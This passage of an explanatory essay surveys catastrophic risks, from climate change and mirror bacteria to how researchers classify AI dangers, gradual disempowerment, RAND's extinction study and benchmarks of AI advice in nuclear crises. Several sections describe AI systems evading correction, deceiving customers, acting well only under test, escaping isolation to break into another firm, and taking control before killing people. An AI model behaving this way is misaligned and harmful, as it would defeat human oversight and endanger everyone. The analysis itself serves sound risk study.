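People also understood the basic mechanism of climate change long before they saw it as a danger. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 5 to 6°C. He expected this to take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal, and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. In 1958, Charles Keeling began measurements that showed carbon dioxide rising much faster than Arrhenius had expected. In 2021, the Intergovernmental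 Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, put the likely warming from a doubling at 2.5 to 4°C.

Scientists still disagree about how bad the worst outcomes could be. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that with about 7°C of warming, some regions would become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors for long. With 11 or 12°C, this would be true of most places where people now live. Even then, cooler regions would remain, so heat alone would be unlikely to kill everyone.

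A runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away, would kill everyone. In 2012, Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to cause this, even in principle. But they warned that scientists poorly understand such hot, steamy atmospheres. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the chance that their argument is wrong.

Climate change could also contribute to extinction indirectly. Luke Kemp and his colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected high levels of warming, and that famine, war and disease might combine with such warming to cause a collapse or even extinction. Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied that researchers already pay too much attention to implausibly high emissions. The two positions are partly compatible, because moderate emissions could still cause severe warming if the climate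 is more sensitive than expected. But nobody has shown in detail how warming would lead to everyone's death, and the case for a global catastrophe short of extinction is much stronger.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, scientists published a warning in *Science* about hypothetical organisms called mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while most of its key sugars are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

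Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024), the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They thought even a less adaptable mirror bacterium could do irreversible harm.

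Nobody has observed such an organism, so this is a prediction from what biologists know about ordinary ones. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, which might slow its spread. The Kazakh news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) says that, according to British scientific advisers, the reversed structure might help the bacterium escape the immune system but might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells.

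Some of the scientists who issued the warning had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly 4 million dollars to two projects that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If researchers had succeeded before anyone examined the danger, they would have taken the risk without knowing it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

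In 2024, the scientists estimated that the technology to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. The Congressional Research Service also describes substantial technical barriers. But in March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

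The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria given what is currently known, but that work on mirror molecules for medicines continue, according to slides from a National Academies meeting. They also suggested considering controls on technologies that could lead to mirror life. One of them, the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, told AAI (2025), an American immunologists' society, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". Researchers and policy specialists discussed the issue again at a conference in Singapore in September 2026.

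RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers from the start. It argues that secrecy would be impractical because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and that working only with allies could provoke the competition the strategy was meant to prevent.

The case against mirror bacteria could contain mistakes, like a case for the safety of a collider. If it does, the danger is probably smaller than the scientists fear. But we would lose little by waiting, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without creating anything alive.

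### How often are warnings wrong?

The precautionary principle holds that governments should sometimes act against a suspected danger before they have proof of harm. Critics see it as a crude tool that can stop new technologies from developing, as Cambridge Network notes in a commentary on the European Environment Agency's work. For the agency's first volume, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

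In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In most of the others, governments had never acted on the alarm, critics had considered only part of the danger, or the precaution had created a different risk.

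Only four cases met their definition of a regulatory false alarm. American officials had encouraged farmers to plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease that did not return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, been reluctant to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs, and run a vaccination campaign against swine flu.

In 1976, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and officials feared that it would return the following winter. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

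Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count is good evidence that critics often use the term "false alarm" too freely, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. The list is not a representative sample of precautions, because it contains cases that critics chose to complain about, mostly from a few publications. It could include too many weak complaints and miss unnecessary rules that nobody challenged.

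Their definition also makes a false alarm difficult to confirm. Regulators must have acted, and scientists must later have at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. This leaves out disputed cases, some of which may prove to be false alarms after more research. It also leaves out the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Many parents in the United Kingdom still refused it, so the false alarm did harm without any regulation.

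The agency was not neutral in this debate. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, attributes opposition to the precautionary principle partly to "vested interests" and to scientists who fail to acknowledge uncertainty. Some opponents certainly had financial motives, but this does not answer the concern that precaution can delay useful technology.

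A high rate of false alarms can be acceptable if prevention is cheap compared with the disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as preventing it. Even if 99 of every 100 warnings were false, acting on all 100 would cost a tenth as much as the one real disaster. The calculation changes when the precaution can kill people, as it did in 1976, or when it keeps a life-saving technology out of use.

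## Where does AI fit among accidents, attacks and unforeseen harms?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that once required a human mind, such as recognising faces, translating or writing computer code. Researchers usually describe three ways it could cause a catastrophe. The first is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The third is structural risk, in which a technology changes incentives and institutions in ways that cause harm without any one actor's fault or malice.

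Misuse is the easiest AI risk to place among the six classes. It is a malicious risk if a small group wants widespread harm, and a conflict risk if states use AI against each other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and technology to create new pathogens, and says AI assistants could multiply that number many times.

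Structural risk spans several classes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of AI that helps one country find another's missiles and submarines. In a crisis, both countries would have more to fear from waiting to attack, even if neither wanted a war. A resulting war would count as a conflict risk even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Other structural risks build up from the choices of many people. They are commons risks if people know about the damage and latent risks if they don't. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares the carbon emissions from AI data centres with CFCs because much of the harm from both falls on people outside the industry.

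Misalignment is hard to classify. It looks like an accident risk, since only a few companies build the most capable AI systems and they do not want a catastrophe. But the system itself may be acting to bring about the harm, as an attacker would.

| Danger | What people know and intend | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A small group uses AI to make a weapon | The group intends widespread harm | Malicious risk |
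| States attack each other with the help of AI | Both sides intend harm | Conflict risk |
| A system pursues aims that its makers did not choose | The makers foresaw this as possible and do not intend it | Accident risk |
| A system does harm in a way that nobody suspected | The makers do not know of the danger | Unseen risk |
| Companies and users hand over decisions until people cannot take them back | At first nobody knows, and later people know but fail to stop together | Latent risk, then commons risk |

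### How the main classifications treat intention

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that people usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. They used "accident" to mean any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and therefore on a single person or machine.

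Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. In such cases, it may be more useful to ask what conditions made a disaster likely than what triggered it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for cases where changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. This can be a matter of degree. Suppose five companies are building dangerous systems, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 34 per cent. Most of the danger remains, and the other four may take more risks as they compete for its former customers.

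Later classifications kept misuse and structure but disagreed about accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues divide accidents into organisational risks, whose causes they call "accidental", and rogue AIs, whose causes they call "internal". Organisational risks resemble the Chernobyl and space shuttle Challenger disasters, in which complex technology and human failings combined. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control, perhaps because they pursue a badly chosen goal to extremes or because their goals have drifted.

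*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, makes a similar division based on what the system knew. An AI agent running a power grid has made a mistake if it overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, but it is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. The paper defines "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that works like an instinct, and cases where training has taught the system that a harmful action is good.

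*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI dangers by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. Its six types are diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has only three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It treats loss of control over an AI system as a malfunction.

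| Classification | People intend the harm | The system pursues an unintended aim | Something fails without any aim | No single actor is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Organisational risks | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal or state weaponisation | Bigger or worse than expected | Bigger or worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
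| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

The table leaves out wilful indifference, in which developers know that their product may do harm but continue anyway. Only Critch and Russell treat this as a separate type. The main categories in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They treat indifference, accidents and competition as conditions that make every kind of danger worse.

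Shah and colleagues' definitions also leave gaps. They define misuse as a user's act against the developer's wishes, so a government using an AI weapon it had built, as planned, would not count as misuse. They accept that their four areas do not cover everything and can overlap, because they chose them to group dangers that call for similar defences. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the company, which would combine misalignment with misuse.

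*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects the risks listed in other classifications. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The documents attribute 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to people. They present 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and leave the rest unclear. These figures measure what people have written about, not how likely each risk is.

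The even split also depends on an unusual definition of "intentional". Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By this standard, drivers who know that exhaust gases warm the climate are warming it intentionally, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would say that the drivers know of the harm but do not intend it. Under Slattery and colleagues' definition, an AI system can have the intention as well as a person.

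### When the device has an aim

In older accidents, the device that failed had no aim. The faulty circuit behind the American false alarm of June 1980 turned zeros into twos, but it did not look for another way to raise the alarm once officers stopped believing it. A misaligned AI system might look for ways around attempts to correct it. Suppose a company trains a system to increase sales, and the system does so by deceiving customers. If managers block one form of deception, the system may find another, perhaps one they are less likely to notice.

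A system has an aim in this sense if it keeps finding routes to the same result, which requires neither consciousness nor hatred of people. The catastrophe need not be that result. In Chin's description of a sudden loss of control, the AI has to be competent enough to carry out a plan that ends in disaster, whether or not it intends the disaster. People might die because their food or electricity was useful for something else, without any person having wanted it.

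We could still call this an accident risk. It meets the definition because the makers are few, they foresaw that the harm was possible, and they do not intend it. As Critch and Russell note, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that the purpose people put into a machine might not be the one they really want. Developers today can hardly say that the general danger is unknown, though a particular system could still surprise them.

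Misalignment is like a virus escaping from a laboratory. The virus can evolve resistance to drugs as though it were trying to survive, but its escape is still an accident. Calling misalignment an accident also keeps attention on the people who decided to build the system. A court can fine a company and a government can close it down, but nobody knows how to deter software by threatening to punish it.

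The case for putting AI in a separate class is that most safeguards against accidents are designed for faults that don't seek out weaknesses. A virus, for example, cannot study a laboratory's alarms or pretend to be harmless during an inspection. Suppose a system has two safeguards, each of which fails independently in one case in a thousand. A random fault will get past both about once in a million cases. But an AI system that could test the safeguards one at a time would need about 2,000 attempts on average to get past both, 1,000 for each. It might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

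Shah and colleagues plan their defences along these lines. Their paper does not cover mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them. For misalignment, they first try to train the system to have the right aims. In case that fails, they also borrow methods from computer security and treat the system like an employee who may be working against the company.

Misaligned AI is partly like an accident and partly like an attack, depending on the stage. Before the system exists, the danger comes from a few people who may build something they know could be harmful, so the usual remedies for accident risk make sense. Once the system is running, stopping it is more like stopping an attacker. We can therefore class it as an accident risk without assuming that the safeguards used for a faulty circuit will work.

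Work to prevent misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that other approaches could in principle avoid this. A system that also refused dangerous requests would reduce the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, provided that users could not trick it into helping.

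### Does "accident" excuse too much?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the AI researcher Krueger (2023) objects to how people use the word "accident". Krueger expects companies to release AI recklessly unless governments regulate them, because other people will bear much of the danger. If a disaster followed, calling it an "accident" would suggest that nobody could have foreseen it, and calling it "misuse" would suggest that someone wanted to destroy the world.

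Krueger thinks neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes people who accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He later clarified that he mainly objected to dividing all the dangers into accidents and misuse, rather than to the words themselves.

A fatal crash in 2018 supports his argument. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, commentators first blamed its vision system. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off, meaning no harm but knowing that this made the car less safe. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly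 thinking of closing the project.

Several researchers replied to Krueger that calling something an accident does not have to excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. President Carter's commission called it an accident and assigned a lot of blame. Rob Bensinger worried that a term such as "recklessness risk" would backfire, because researchers who did not feel reckless would assume it did not apply to them.

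Byrnes also thought the distinction too useful to give up. In his experience, newcomers to the subject tend to assume that AI could kill everyone only if somebody wanted it to, so they need a word for the case in which the people who switched it on did not want that.

Shah thought that calling a harm "structural" would excuse developers more than calling it an "accident", since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when competition is pushing them to be less careful.

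The replies are right about ordinary usage, but Krueger is right that two categories are too few. American criminal law often distinguishes four states of mind: wanting to cause a harm, knowing that it will happen, consciously ignoring a serious risk of it, and failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A choice between accident and misuse treats the last three alike. The six classes partly solve this by defining an accident risk as one that people foresaw, so anyone who puts misalignment in this class is saying that its makers took a chance. But, as with laboratories, the classes don't separate careful developers from careless ones.

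### Two imagined break-ins

Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company tries to isolate the agents, but some get out and break into another firm's computers to learn how the test is scored.

The company's staff wanted the agents to hack, but only as part of the test. They tried to isolate the agents, which suggests that they had foreseen some danger. Nobody used the agents to harm the other firm, so the break-in would not be misuse. If the agents knew that the company did not want the break-in, it would not be a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense either.

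The break-in would then be an accident in the sense that no person intended it, even though the agents directed it. Investigators might find this hard to establish, because an agent's written reasons may not reveal what caused its behaviour. If the agents had worked together, few classifications would cover that part of the danger. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of the classifications they reviewed included dangers from interactions between AI systems.

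Now suppose the company doesn't intend to give its AI model access to a real target, but misconfigures the test, and the model breaks into a real organisation.

Here, the classification depends on what evidence the model had that its target was real. A model that mistook a real organisation for part of the exercise would have been following its instructions, and the fault would lie with whoever set up the test. This would resemble the American false alarm of 1979, when test data got into the live warning system. A model that had clear evidence that the organisation was real and attacked anyway would be misaligned. The damage would be the same in both cases, but correcting the set-up would remove the underlying fault only in the first.

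Once other developers heard of either break-in, they would know more about the danger, much as biologists did after the mousepox experiment. A company that then ran similar tests with the same precautions would be accepting a danger it had good reason to expect. Krueger does not want the word "accident" to hide that kind of decision.

### Losing control slowly

AI could also do lasting harm without a sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a rapid takeover by a very capable system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived.

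Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to consider what people want. If AI does most of the work, produces most of the tax revenue and fights the wars, those reasons weaken. Any company or country that pays more to keep people in charge may lose out to competitors.

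Critch and Russell illustrate the process with a story they call the "production web". Competing firms buy software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Firms that insist on human staff cannot match the prices of automated ones, and most fail. Eventually, automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need, so they can operate without people.

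In one scenario, companies run by AI make goods cheaper, and at first nearly everyone benefits. The companies' objectives, learned by imitating human business leaders, are a vague mixture of profit, size and status. By the time the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down.

This danger belongs with latent and commons risks because very many people contribute to it through choices that may each seem harmless or sensible. It is latent for people who have never thought about the combined effect, but has become a commons risk for those who take the warnings seriously, as CFCs did after 1974. The evidence so far is much weaker than the chemical evidence about ozone was.

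In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. He suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but buying one will save his company. Grace argues that if the systems do take over, the result is misuse because Bob chose it, misalignment because the systems' strange aims prevailed, and perhaps an accident by the lawmakers who left the decision to him.

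The six classes describe this case better than those three words do. This is a commons risk because Bob and the other buyers know about the harm and gain from adding to it, though they do not seek it. There are so many buyers that persuading Bob alone would change almost nothing.

A convincing precedent is hard to find. Chin suggests the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped wipe almost a trillion dollars off American share prices. These programs had taken years to become so important, and they interacted in ways that nobody had planned. But the crash was quick and obvious, the market recovered within half an hour, and Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their life or autonomy. We also have no measurement of human control that could reveal a gradual loss as clearly as the readings at Halley Bay revealed the loss of ozone.

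Another objection is that people would notice and respond. Voters who lost their jobs would have good reason to demand taxes or limits on AI while they still had power, and governments have acted together before, against CFCs. Critch and Russell answer that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to restrict. AI may be closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs, because it is useful in nearly every industry and has no obvious substitute.

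A more basic objection is that a slow loss of control may just be misalignment spread across many companies. If every system did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to stop. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, an owner who did so would lose business to rivals, and people who owned no such systems would lose influence anyway. Their argument is a good reason to think that most people could lose power even if every system obeyed its owner. It is less convincing as an explanation of how everyone could lose power, because the remaining owners would still be in control and could agree to stop together.

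## Could AI kill everyone where other technologies could not?

Nuclear war and engineered disease could each kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for one disaster to reach them all, some communities could cut themselves off, and survivors would adapt. A very capable AI system might overcome these obstacles by responding to what survivors did. AI could also make nuclear war, disease or unforeseen harm more likely or more severe, even if no AI system were trying to hurt anyone.

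### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

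RAND researchers studied nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion about each.

| Route | Verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
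| Engineered diseases | Extinction is possible, but they could not say whether it is likely | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, though AI's role in it is unclear | Somebody would have to make huge amounts of gas without being stopped |

Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

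Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but producing that much gas in secret would be very hard. At the early-1970s production rate of the two most common CFCs, making 300 million tonnes would take 375 years. Scientists have detected far smaller illegal emissions of CFC-11, although air measurements would not reveal a stockpile before its release.

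Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of killing everyone
- control of physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

They think an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that had all four, perhaps unintentionally. We can't get a tiny probability by multiplying four small ones, because a system good at long-term planning would probably be better at several of these things at once.

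The study is less reassuring than its hypothesis suggests, because a danger can be serious without being conclusive, and because the team mainly examined three routes to extinction one at a time. They acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It saw no reason an advanced AI would limit itself to three routes, and doubted that people could predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are.

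Its main objection is that an AI could take control long before it killed everyone. Conquerors rarely need to wipe out a population to rule it. In 1940, the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

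One reader objected that this changes the question, because the RAND team had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The reader also asked for a concrete strategy the team had missed. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order some people to kill others, as in past genocides, and that an AI in control would have no need to hurry.

The Observatory's argument weakens two of RAND's four requirements. An AI in control would no longer have to hide, and it could keep people alive to run power stations until machines replaced them. But it would still need a reason to kill everyone. The argument also starts from an AI that already has control, which would be very difficult to gain.

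The comparison with the Netherlands is also imperfect. People who thought an AI would kill them anyway would have more reason to keep fighting than the Dutch, most of whom could expect to survive surrender. On the other hand, outside armies eventually freed the Netherlands, and there would be no outside army to free the whole planet.

### An opponent that reacts

The best reason to think AI could cause extinction where other technologies could not is that a sufficiently capable AI could respond to people's defences as an army does, but without soldiers' need for food and air or their usual wish for their own side to survive. Soot from a nuclear war would fall out of the air at the same rate whether or not people had found a way to live through the cold. A virus can evolve, but it can't learn that an island has closed its ports and look for another way in.

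Suppose there are 1,000 isolated groups, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving a disaster. The chance that they all die is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten groups survive. Suppose an opponent then searches for the surviving groups and destroys half of those remaining each year. After ten years, the average number left is about 0.01, so the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 per cent.

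These numbers are invented, and the groups' chances would not be independent, since a loss of sunlight would affect them all. But the example shows why a weaker opponent that keeps searching can be more dangerous than a single, much more destructive event.

Searching for survivors takes effort, however, and an AI would need a reason to do it. An AI pursuing land or electricity would gain little by hunting a few thousand people who could no longer interfere. The RAND team went further and concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody or something intended it.

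AI might kill everyone without intending to. People have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by taking over their habitats. If automated industry used up the world's oxygen, as in Critch and Russell's story of the "production web", it could kill the last survivors without looking for them.

### What could prevent it?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, or people might ban it before it did. If it did become that powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity would be destroyed only if all four failed. If each had a 50 per cent chance of working after those before it had failed, the chance of destruction would be 0.5^4, or 6.25 per cent. The paper's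 definition of "destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, so this figure covers more than extinction.

Current AI systems depend on human industry for electricity, repairs and computer chips that are extremely difficult to make, which is a good reason to think they could not cause extinction. The RAND team expected that if a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure AI relies on would almost certainly shut down. But this protection would weaken if robots did more of the work. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI would not have to be more intelligent than people to become dangerous, because millions of systems with human-level abilities might come to control much of the economy and many weapons.

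According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. These cases are a reason to take the aims of future systems seriously, but breaking into a computer is much easier than running the world's factories without people.

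People might also notice an AI's preparations and stop it. A failed attempt could persuade governments to ban powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But car crashes kill more than a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars. A ban on AI would also require rival countries and companies to stop together, although each could gain by carrying on. Some preparations might not look suspicious, since companies already have commercial reasons to build data centres and robots.

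Even a small chance of missing a dangerous system could add up. If the chance of destruction were 1 in 10,000 every year, the total chance would reach about 26 per cent over 3,000 years. It could stay much lower if safety kept improving. Cappelen and colleagues think AI could help improve safety, but they expect periods in which new abilities get ahead of the safeguards.

Rival AI systems might prevent one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues include this possibility but doubt that such a balance would last. Rivalry might not protect people either, because two systems fighting each other could destroy farmland and power stations that neither meant to attack, just as a nuclear war could starve countries that took no part in it.

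Finally, AI systems might never want to destroy humanity, even if they don't care about us. A system might be interested only in mathematics, for example. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that an indifferent system could still compete with people for resources or resist their control, and that companies would keep building more useful systems to replace it.

These are good reasons to expect some conflict, but they fall well short of showing that an AI would want everyone dead. Cappelen and colleagues describe one outcome in which AI rules the Earth and leaves people in something like a wildlife refuge. Humanity would survive, though this could still be an existential catastrophe.

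### Advice in a nuclear crisis

AI can make older dangers worse even if it has no aims of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and suggests that AI may affect all three. It could give attackers new abilities, make complex systems harder to understand, and leave people less time to respond. If it raised each factor by a fifth, total risk would rise by about 73 per cent. Nobody can measure these factors precisely, so the formula is a way of organising the problem.

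Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. AI could still influence the information and options that leaders see.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight large language models, the kind of AI used in chatbots. In 76 of the scenarios, the models had to recommend how far a state should escalate a crisis. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and most of these recommended only a threat. When the researchers asked a question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. An officer who asked just once could therefore receive confident advice without knowing that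 the model might answer differently if asked again.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
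| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although its original choices were already very aggressive. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model ever made a concession, even when losing.

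Models used nuclear weapons much more in Payne's experiment than in Jensen and colleagues', perhaps because his crises developed over many turns and one side had to win. Neither experiment shows what models would recommend in a real crisis, or whether leaders would listen. But both give good reasons not to rely on such advice when time is short. AI might also help officers recognise a false alarm, if they could still check the sensors independently. If everyone relied on the same faulty system, they could all make the same mistake, as in November 1979.

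Researchers at RAND examined six ways in which AI could contribute to war, including accidents, bad advice and shifts in military power. They concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear deterrence discourages attacks. AI could still make war somewhat more likely. If it raised a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war to 1.2 per cent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would rise from about 63 to 70 per cent.

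### Help with biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

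Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, and more of its members reached nearly every intermediate step. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

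So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

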